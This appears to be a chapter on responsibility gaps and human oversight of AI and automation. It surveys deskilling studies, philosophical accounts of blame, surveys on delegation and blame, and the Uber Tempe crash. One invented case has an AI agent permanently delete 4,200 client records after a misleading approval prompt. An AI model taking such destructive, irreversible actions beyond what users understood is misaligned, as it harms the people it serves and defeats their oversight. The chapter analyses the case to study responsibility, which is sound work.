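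The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The result fits Bainbridge's warning that automation weakens the skills people need when they have to work without it.

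But Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

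The procedures done with AI are a further reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Randomised trials had found that such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points. The doctors' skills may have declined so much that the software couldn't make up for it, but a change in the patients or the workload would also have lowered detection both with and without AI. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the decline in unaided detection.

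A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

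| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. The trial was too small to rule out a modest decline, and the less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss.

The two studies also tested different situations, because the Norwegian doctors knew the software was gone, while the Polish doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. If the Polish decline was real, those doctors may have been less attentive because they had come to expect help, rather than less able to recognise an adenoma. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some doctors to alternate between days with and without AI, and others to give it up completely.

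## Theories of who is responsible when control is shared

Philosophers traditionally hold that a person can be blamed for harm only if she had enough control over what happened and knew enough about what she was doing. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who gives a patient a mislabelled drug lacks knowledge.

Dividing a task can leave each party with too little control or too little knowledge to be responsible for the outcome. In the case of the $600 refund, the clerk had some control and the developer had some knowledge, but neither had enough of both. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) points out that companies and government offices had this problem long before AI.

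### Matthias's argument

The operating manual of an ordinary machine determines who is responsible in most cases. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives the example of a candle, whose "manual" is common knowledge. If someone burns down her house with a candle, she is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode and she couldn't have prepared for it. The manufacturer passes control of a product to the operator by specifying how it behaves.

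Matthias argues that this breaks down for machines that keep learning while in use:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough knowledge and control of its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns on the job changes the rules it acts on, so its maker can't predict or prevent a particular action.
3. Increasingly, the operator can't supervise it either, because it has more information than she does, works too fast, or would cost too much to watch.
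4. Therefore, for some of the machine's actions, it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Society could avoid this responsibility gap by giving up such machines. Matthias thinks it won't, because simpler programs can't do jobs such as medical diagnosis and traffic control. He therefore calls for changes in moral practice and law.

One of his examples is a group of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually be as short as possible overall, but a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors first.

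The second step is the weakest. The manufacturer could have known that somebody would be stranded, even if it couldn't have known that it would be this executive. Likewise, a developer that sells a refund agent with 95% accuracy does so knowing that one refund in twenty will be wrong. Matthias concedes that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling its product without a proper warning, but treats this as a separate issue. For AI agents it may be the main issue, since developers rarely make decisions about single refunds.

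The argument may also apply beyond the learning machines Matthias had in mind, because an agent can be unpredictable without learning while in use. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that Matthias describes only one kind of gap, in culpability. They distinguish three others.

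| Kind of responsibility | What it requires | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Accepting blame for wrongdoing | A self-driving car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | A doctor can't tell her patient why the software led her to a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials justifying their decisions to the public | A private contractor can't or won't explain mistakes in a state's welfare software |
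| Active responsibility | Working to prevent harm and promote shared values | A manager sincerely believes that protecting users' privacy isn't her job |

A remedy for one gap may not close another. If the shop's agent recorded a clear reason for each refund decision, customers would get explanations, but there might still be nobody to blame for a bad decision. Customers could also receive compensation from an insurance fund without getting an explanation.

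The active kind concerns what people do before anything goes wrong. Some people don't realise they have a duty. Others know their duty but lack the training to carry it out or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors. A lecture on responsibility might help a clerk who thinks the agent's accuracy is solely the developer's responsibility, but it wouldn't help one who knows she should check and has three hundred prompts to clear.

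Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that if people can always excuse themselves, they will have less incentive to take care, and victims will be less likely to receive compensation. Victims may also want someone to blame so badly that they accept a scapegoat.

### Sceptics

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman distinguishes three groups: those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who find them worrying. Daniel Tigard, one of the doubters, argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technology.

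Everyday life offers some support for this. If a restaurant serves a spoiled meal, the manager apologises, replaces it and speaks to the kitchen staff, although she never touched the food. Likewise, a customer whose refund an AI agent wrongly refused could demand an explanation and her money from the shop, and expect it to fix the agent. Neither case requires proof that one person had full control. But this approach works best when the victim knows what happened and can find a business that is able to pay. It also doesn't show that anyone deserves blame, which was Matthias's concern.

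Other sceptics accept that culpability gaps exist but deny that they are a moral problem. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse without anyone being at fault. Society accepts such collapses if engineers have taken all reasonable precautions. For AI, Simpson and Müller would require the lowest technologically feasible failure rate, and would want the risk kept low for each person as well as overall.

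Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes an answer to the disputed question of what counts as reasonable care. Engineers have established standards for bridges, whereas the behaviour of an AI system may depend on its manufacturer, programmers and users. This is a good reason not to dismiss the problem today, but it also suggests that better standards would shrink it.

John Danaher sees some responsibility gaps as beneficial. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that machines could relieve people of some of the burden of tragic choices, but only if we accept that nobody will be fully responsible for the result. This argument might apply when a hospital has one bed for two dying patients, but it does not excuse a wrong refund, which involves no tragic choice.

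### Tracking and tracing

The idea of meaningful human control comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people should keep such control, but it wasn't clear what that meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions. Having a person in the loop isn't enough to satisfy either one, since she may only be pressing a button by reflex when a light comes on.

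The first condition, *tracking*, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if either were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A refund agent could similarly learn to approve photographs taken on kitchen tables, because most genuine complaints included one. The shop might not notice until the agent rejected a genuine complaint from a customer who had photographed her cracked kettle in the garden.

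*Tracing* is the condition that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects.

The same person has to both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon because of poor training. The two groups together meet both requirements, but no individual does, so there is a responsibility gap. The same could happen if the refund agent's developer knows the agent misreads handwritten receipts and leaves the checking to the shop, while the shop assumes the agent can read anything.

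Tracing can lead back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be in no state to control her car when she crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive. Similarly, a pilot should find out before a flight whether the aircraft's automatic systems will let him do what he ought to do, and their designers should make it feasible for him to check. By this reasoning, the shop's manager should look at an approval prompt before the agent goes live. She could then have meaningful control over refunds she never sees, and a clerk could answer every prompt without having it.

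The account has limits, some of which its proponents acknowledge. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, so control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. People can also disagree about which reasons are relevant, as when the clerk wants speed and the customer wants care. Tracing requires at least one responsible person, but it provides no way to divide blame among several or to decide who should pay.

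### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what one particular person, the overseer, needs in order to reduce risk. They give four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can change what the system does, or at least its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, the risk and the ways to reduce it.
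- *Self-control*: she can decide what to do and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

They argue that the first three conditions are enough to make the overseer morally responsible, and that she is effective if she also has fitting intentions. So if a clerk understands that a refund is wrong and could easily stop it but doesn't bother, she is responsible for the shop's loss but is not an effective overseer.

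Overseers' intentions can go wrong without malice. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who also has to check her company's software for unfairness. If the only way to correct an unfair result is to interview candidates who look weaker on paper, doing so conflicts with her task of picking the best ones. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers can't stop ill-intentioned overseers but can make good intentions more likely by making the work satisfying.

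The conditions are deliberately vague about how much power or knowledge is enough, because this depends on the setting. They also describe a single person, whereas *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) spreads oversight over several layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one AI-generated report, a developer might notice accuracy falling over many reports and retrain the system, and a compliance officer might order the retraining. The radiologist can't retrain the system, so it would be unfair to blame her if the same error keeps coming back.

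### The deleted records

In an invented case, a twelve-person accountancy firm uses an AI agent to manage its files. The office manager asks it to "tidy up the old client records". The agent treats any record unopened for two years as old and displays the prompt "Clean up 4,200 outdated records?" She approves, thinking it will archive them. It permanently deletes them, including some that belong to current clients. The firm has no backup, and reconstructing the records costs $80,000.

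| Party | What it could know | What it could prevent | What it could afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | That some users would misunderstand "clean up", but not which records this firm needed | It could have made deletions reversible and written a clearer prompt | The whole loss, if it spreads the cost over all its customers |
| Deployer (the firm) | Which records mattered and that it had no backup, but not how the agent would interpret "old" | It could have kept backups or denied the agent permission to delete | Backups, but $80,000 only with difficulty |
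| User (the office manager) | That her request was vague, but not that current records were at risk | She could have refused or asked what the agent meant | A few minutes of checking, but not the loss |

Each party could have prevented the loss, but none knew everything that mattered. There are at least three ways to decide who should bear the loss.

If responsibility is divided **by control**, the developer and the firm should take most of it, because they had more control over whether a mistake would be permanent. The office manager made the last decision, but the prompt hid what she was deciding. This rule suits blame because it relies on the traditional conditions of control and knowledge, but it doesn't give each party a percentage share. If the developer and the firm can both show that they couldn't have foreseen how the agent would interpret "old", nobody may be responsible under this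 rule, in which case the loss stays with the firm and its clients.

**Responsibility by benefit** means that those who gain from the agent pay for its mistakes in proportion to their gain. If the agent saves the firm $6,000 a year and earns the developer $1,200, the firm would pay about $66,700 of the $80,000 loss and the developer about $13,300. The office manager, whose salary is the same either way, would pay nothing. Under this rule, someone pays even when nobody is at fault. Matthias notes that society already spreads the cost of such cases through taxes and insurance. But a developer that pays only a sixth of each loss may skip a safeguard that would save more overall than it costs.

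Under the **cheapest prevention** theory, the party that could have avoided the loss at the lowest cost bears it, which gives that party a reason to take precautions. Suppose each firm using the agent has a 1% chance per year of an $80,000 loss, so its expected loss is $800 a year. The developer could keep deleted files for 30 days for $50,000 a year, or $10 for each of its 5,000 customers. The table compares this precaution with two others, using illustrative figures.

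| Precaution | Yearly cost per firm | Losses prevented | Net saving per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer holds deleted files for 30 days | $10 | 90% | $710 |
| The firm keeps separate backups | $600 | 95% | $160 |
| The office manager checks a sample of files before approving | $150 | 50% | $250 |

The developer is the obvious choice here. But if it had only 50 customers, holding the files would cost $1,000 per firm and save only $720, and the office manager's check would appear to be the best precaution. If she caught only 13.6% of the mistakes, the rate at which testers refused dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, her checking would cost $150 and save about $109, so the firm's backups would be the best choice.

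The result therefore depends on how well people check, and a company that assumes its staff are careful will see human review as a cheap option. The rule also does not establish blame, because the party that could have prevented a loss most cheaply may be a developer that had no way of foreseeing it.

These rules work better when each is used for a different purpose. Cheapest prevention is a sensible basis for assigning duties in advance. If someone then neglects a duty, the control they had helps determine how much blame they deserve. Benefit is most useful for sharing losses that occur even though everyone took reasonable care. In this case, the developer should have made deletions reversible. If it had done so and the firm had switched the feature off to save storage, most of the responsibility would shift to the firm.

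### Naming an overseer

After the loss, the firm might appoint the office manager as its AI records supervisor. Critics would object that this only gives the firm someone to blame next time. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. A person who takes the blame for a system she barely controls is sometimes called a moral crumple zone.

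The objection holds if the firm changes only her title. She can still refuse a request, so she has some causal power, but she sees no more of the files than before. If the firm judges her by how quickly she clears requests, it also gives her a reason to approve them. Under the conditions in Sterz and colleagues, she is no more responsible for a hidden deletion than she was without the title.

But leaving oversight unassigned can be just as bad. In the weapons example, the problem arose partly because the programmers thought the commanders were responsible. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight must be explicitly assigned and trained for because it doesn't arise by itself. Appointing someone to oversee a system can therefore create real control if that person also gets the powers, the information and the time to use them.

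One way to check is to imagine that the office manager does her new job as well as anyone reasonably could, and ask whether the records would survive. With one vague prompt a week, they might, because she could ask the agent what it planned to delete. With three hundred prompts a day, the records probably wouldn't survive. The firm would have to reduce the number of prompts, show her which clients are affected and let her refuse without penalty.

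Accountability can make overseers more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it. The firm could instead ask its overseer for a written reason when she approves a permanent deletion. It would also need to put a colleague in charge of backups and the agent's permissions, unless it gave her authority over those. It would then be fair to hold her responsible for whether she read the list of clients, and her colleague for whether the agent could permanently delete their records.

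## Surveys on how much control people want and whom they blame

An office manager who starts overseeing an AI agent may not want that role, and others may blame her for failures she could not have prevented. Surveys have examined how people want to divide work with AI and whom they blame when something goes wrong under shared control.

### What workers want from AI agents

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 about 844 computer-based tasks, such as assessing the risk of a loan. The tasks came from a US Department of Labor database, and workers rated only those they knew from their own occupation. They first described their work in a short recorded interview, and the survey prompted them to consider whether they enjoyed each task and feared losing their jobs.

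The workers placed each task on the Human Agency Scale. Unlike most automation scales, it uses higher numbers for more human involvement. The right-hand column applies the scale to the cracked kettle.

| Level | Human involvement | The refund |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The agent does the task alone | It settles the complaint |
| H2 | The agent needs a little human input to do its best | It settles the complaint after the clerk answers one question |
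| H3 | The agent and the person are equal partners and do better than either alone | It checks the order while the clerk judges the photograph |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to succeed | It gathers the facts, but the clerk has to decide |
| H5 | The agent can't work without continuous human involvement | The clerk guides it through the whole case |

Fifty-two AI researchers and practitioners rated the same tasks based on what was feasible with current technology. Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9% of tasks. Workers wanted more involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks, and less for about a quarter.

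Workers most often chose equal partnership in 47 of the 104 occupations. Experts most often chose H1 in 16 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents. Five of those 16 were among the ten occupations where workers and experts disagreed most. Editors were the only group of workers who mostly chose H5.

These figures are hard to interpret because the survey asked how much collaboration would be needed to do a task effectively. A clerk might choose H3 because she expects the agent to misread photographs, and switch to H1 if it stopped misreading them. Shao and colleagues call her answer the level she desires, but it may partly reflect how well she expects the agent to perform.

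A separate question avoided this problem. Workers rated how much they would want AI to do a task if it could do it completely. Their average rating was favourable for 46.1% of tasks, and the most common reason was that automation would free time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, the average rating was favourable for only 17.1% of tasks. Workers were somewhat less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed.

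The experts' ratings are not a reliable standard either, because the experts agreed with each other only moderately and were judging the agents of early 2025. Workers' preference for H3 also doesn't show that an equal partnership would get the best results. In the experiments that Vaccaro and her co-authors combined, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone.

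### How much autonomy developers and users accept

For *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked software developers at Microsoft to describe where they did and didn't want AI in their work. Three language models sorted 1,535 answers from 448 developers by the highest level of autonomy each answer allowed. Two researchers recoded a sample and largely agreed with the models.

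In 74% of the answers, developers would let AI at most produce work that needed their approval before taking effect. In another 10%, they would let AI go ahead unless they stopped it, and in 16% they accepted full automation. Developers were most restrictive about planning, design and dealing with people, where they typically allowed AI only to make suggestions.

Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, though they still welcomed its advice. One said of code review that "marking my approval puts my name on it". Those who identified strongly with a task were less willing to give up the final decision, while those who found a task mentally demanding were more willing. AI's mistakes may also be hardest to spot in demanding tasks, so developers could be giving up the final decision where their review matters most.

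The sample came from one company that encourages the use of AI, and the analysis covered fewer than 6% of the 8,000 developers invited. Choudhuri and colleagues argue that resistance that persists despite this encouragement is more telling. But developers with strong opinions may have been more likely to write usable answers.

Outside work, how much people want AI to do varies at least as much. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults who had used AI how much of each of nine everyday tasks they wanted it to do. Participants wanted AI to do a lot or all of the task in 41% of cases and none of it in 16%. They most wanted to delegate travel and communication. For mental health and emotional support, they wanted no automation in 32% of cases. People who trusted the AI agent more wanted it to do more, but worries about privacy made no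 measurable difference after the researchers accounted for other factors.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps some involvement or the final say. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Yet participants explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or overrule what the AI did in only 8.8% of the written answers, while in 48% they asked the AI to do the task itself. Some may have taken their right to refuse for granted, since they were asked only how they would like the AI to do the task.

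People may want more control over harmless tasks than over dangerous ones. In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), 126 people, mostly in Germany, chose how much autonomy an AI agent in a car should have. They generally wanted it to make suggestions or wait for approval. But they accepted more autonomy for overtaking another vehicle (an average rating of 1.48) than for starting a film (0.53), even though mistakes are more dangerous when overtaking. They may simply have wanted to choose their own entertainment, in which case their answers are a poor guide to where safety checks belong.

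### When people don't do what they said they wanted

Most of the Microsoft developers wanted to approve AI's work, yet many Claude Code users let it run commands without asking first. The comparison doesn't prove that anyone acted against their stated wishes, because these are different groups of people, and a developer who wants to approve a finished feature may not care about approving every command along the way.

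Yan's experiment on permission rules is better evidence, because it recorded both the preferences and the later decisions of the same people. Most had asked the agent to consult them, but they usually approved its requests, even for excessive actions.

A survey also can't easily reproduce the conditions under which people supervise an agent. For example, someone answering a questionnaire about refunds hasn't just processed three hundred of them, so they may not feel the fatigue that software practitioners mentioned to Salerno and colleagues.

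Researchers can narrow this gap by having people use a real agent after they state their preferences. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) surveyed 64 students, partly about how much control they liked to keep, and selected some of them to use OpenClaw. One aim was to find out whether users were dissatisfied because the agent made errors or because it went beyond what they thought they had authorised. A company could run a longer version by asking new users how much they want to approve and comparing their answers with their settings six months later.

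### Blame in cars with two drivers

Studies of blame usually describe an invented accident and ask people to judge those involved. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described cars with a main driver and a second driver whose job was to correct the first. Either driver could be a person or a machine, and a pedestrian died in every case.

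In a "bad intervention", the main driver correctly stayed on course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing. The table shows average ratings out of 100 from the first experiment, which had 786 participants, as reported in the study's 2018 preprint, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*. The ratings combine how much participants blamed each driver with how far they thought each driver caused the death.

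| Main driver | Second driver | Who made a mistake | Person's rating | Machine's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Machine | Machine | 19 | 84 |
| Machine | Person | Person | 87 | 16 |
| Person | Machine | Both | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Person | Both | 73 | 57 |

When only one driver made a mistake, participants put most of the blame on that driver, whether it was a person or a machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the person more, regardless of which was the main driver.

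Participants seem to have blamed the machine less when a person was present. In a second experiment, a self-driving car that failed to avoid the pedestrian received a blame score of 76, compared with 60 when a person was supposed to be monitoring it. A manufacturer could therefore attract less blame by adding a human monitor, even one who had little chance of preventing a crash.

The difference was much smaller in the most representative sample. When the researchers presented the cases as newspaper articles to 375 people, the person scored about 11 points higher than the machine on a 100-point scale. When they repeated this with 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population, the gap was under 3 points. That gap was still statistically significant, but it is a weak basis for predicting that the public will excuse manufacturers.

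In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, participants read about a crash in which the driver's ability to step in had declined, in some cases because her mind had wandered. They recognised that she was less aware and less able to intervene, but still put most of the blame on her. This conflicts with the traditional view that blame requires enough control. It also suggests that a clerk might get little sympathy for approving the $600 refund, even from people who knew about her three hundred prompts.

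### Why other studies blame the machine more

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found what looks like the opposite. People blamed an automated vehicle more for its mistakes than they blamed a human driver, however difficult the situation was.

The difference arises partly because these participants compared two separate drivers, whereas those in the shared-control experiments judged a person and a machine that had both failed to prevent the same death. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the 2018 preprint also reports on cars with only one driver, and there human and machine drivers who failed to swerve both scored 76. Some of the remaining difference may be due to the driving situations, since Franklin and his co-authors deliberately varied their difficulty.

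According to earlier research cited in the study of partially automated vehicles, people shift responsibility to the vehicle or its manufacturer if the occupant has no switch, pedal or steering wheel to override it. Giving occupants a way to intervene can therefore expose them to more blame, even if they could not have used it in time.

How much people blame each party also depends on which parties the researchers mention. In the shared-control experiments, participants who judged the industry's part rated either the car or the company that made it, never both. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) added a developer to cases that had previously involved only a user and an AI system. Participants then rated the user as less responsible, but their judgement of the AI barely changed. Studies that leave out the developer may therefore overstate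 how much people blame the user.

People can give a different answer when asked who should pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. The paper also cites research in which real jurors held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals.

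### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to the blame people want to put on the AI itself. Each of 199 US participants acted as a juror in two of four invented cases, including one about a harmful weight-loss plan and one about an AI system that deleted a business's data. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system. About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case.

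The researchers then told all the participants that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants who had given identical first answers in a case about a leaked manuscript gave quite different second answers.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
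| Participant P167, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant P099, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant P033, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

P167 moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. P099 raised each of the other parties' shares a little, keeping them in the same proportion to each other. P033 reduced the deployer's share and put much more on the victim and the user.

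People had blamed the AI in 97 of the answers. In 71 of these (73%), the victim or the user ended up with a noticeably larger share of the blame than before. This includes answers like P099's. If we count only increases beyond what proportional sharing would produce, the figure falls to 27%. Which figure to use depends on whether a deployer should answer for everything its AI does, much as an employer answers for an employee, and the experiment can't settle that. It also had no comparison group that answered twice without any other change, so some of the changes may have been second thoughts.

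Participants blamed the AI in 37% of answers about the deleted data but in only about 10% of those about the weight-loss plan. Either of two differences between the cases could explain this result. The AI acted in the data case but only gave advice in the weight-loss case, and the researchers wrote only the data case so that the deployer contributed to the harm.

### From questionnaires to juries

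Awad and his co-authors fear that juries will excuse carmakers too readily when both the driver and the car make mistakes, leaving them too little reason to improve their designs. They suggest that national safety rules may be needed instead. Their result points the same way as a 2025 verdict in Florida, where a jury put more of the fault for a fatal crash on the driver than on Tesla.

Participants' ratings don't translate directly into a verdict. They rated each driver separately, so when a person was driving and both drivers failed, the two scores added up to 131. Jurors who divide fault have to make the shares add up to 100%, so they must weigh the parties against each other, which participants didn't have to do. Jurors also hear evidence and argue with each other. Awad and his co-authors acknowledge that their participants knew the cases were invented, and that real crashes involve distressing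 details and press commentary that could change people's reactions.

Experiments with mock juries that deliberate could make forecasts of verdicts more accurate. A good forecast may be enough for a manufacturer setting prices or an insurer setting premiums, but not for a regulator. People blamed the driver even when they accepted that she was less able to intervene, so a regulator that assigned duties according to public opinion could hold her responsible for a crash that only the manufacturer could have prevented.

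## Accident reports: how divided control failed

Participants in blame studies are given the facts of an invented crash and asked to judge it. After a real accident, investigators first have to establish who could have prevented it, what that person knew, and how much time they had to act. The answers were very different for a self-driving test car, two Boeing airliners, a coding agent, and an AI agent that nobody was watching.

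### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself along a route Uber had mapped, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. Uber's rules required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake, and to take over in an emergency.

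In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
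| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Is looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will stay in the next lane | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and begins a one-second pause without sounding an alert | Is looking down |
| 1 | Continues the pause | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Is looking at the road |
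| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path. Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and several told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them.

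Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over. If the car could still avoid the collision afterwards, it would brake as hard as its settings allowed. If it couldn't, it would only sound an alert and slow gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The design therefore left the worst emergencies to the driver, and in this one the alert sounded when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

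Vasquez could have seen Herzberg much earlier. She had a clear line of sight from 350 feet away, 5.6 seconds before impact. If she had taken 1.5 seconds to react after noticing Herzberg, then braked as hard as police calculated the car could on that road, she would have stopped in about 170 feet. She could therefore have taken nearly three seconds to notice Herzberg and still avoided her. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to prevent the crash or reduce its severity.

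But Vasquez had spent about a third of the drive looking down. Her phone had been streaming a television show since before the car reached a public road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records contained no interaction near the time of the crash. Nineteen minutes before the crash, when the system warned her that it was disengaging, she had taken control within three seconds. She could evidently respond to a timely alert, even if she wasn't reliably watching the road.

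### What Uber had removed

The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results may be optimistic. Uber and Volvo solved both technical problems after the crash, and Uber then kept the emergency braking on.

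Uber had also removed the second employee who, until autumn 2017, rode in each test car and recorded unusual events on a laptop. It gave both jobs to the driver, partly so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) notes that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. A second person might have seen Herzberg, or told Vasquez to put the phone away.

The remaining check was a camera pointed at the driver. Uber managers rarely looked at the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Their reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, and they retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

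The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB says it doesn't assign blame, and US law bars its reports from civil suits for damages. But a reader who sees only the first sentence of the probable cause could easily conclude that Vasquez alone was to blame.

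Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors had found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company.

An Arizona State Law Journal article, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in Vasquez's position to respond instantly. It isn't reasonable to expect a response to an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, but her job was to watch continuously, which would have given her more than five seconds. It is harder to say whether a company can expect someone to watch a car drive itself around the same loop for months. In the laboratory, people who monitored a predictable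 system while doing other tasks became less vigilant within about 20 minutes. To keep its operators attentive, Uber had a rule against using phones, but it seldom checked whether they followed it.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone at the front of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation instead of the operator. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, notes in its summary of Elish's idea that this can happen by accident as well as by design.

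Elish was responding partly to the promise that a human in the loop can always overrule the machine. *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, a University of Miami School of Law introduction to an earlier talk, contrasts that promise with the more complicated way people and robots share control in practice. The newspaper column *This morning’s Observer column* applies the term "moral crumple zone" to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner, and the safety driver in Tempe.

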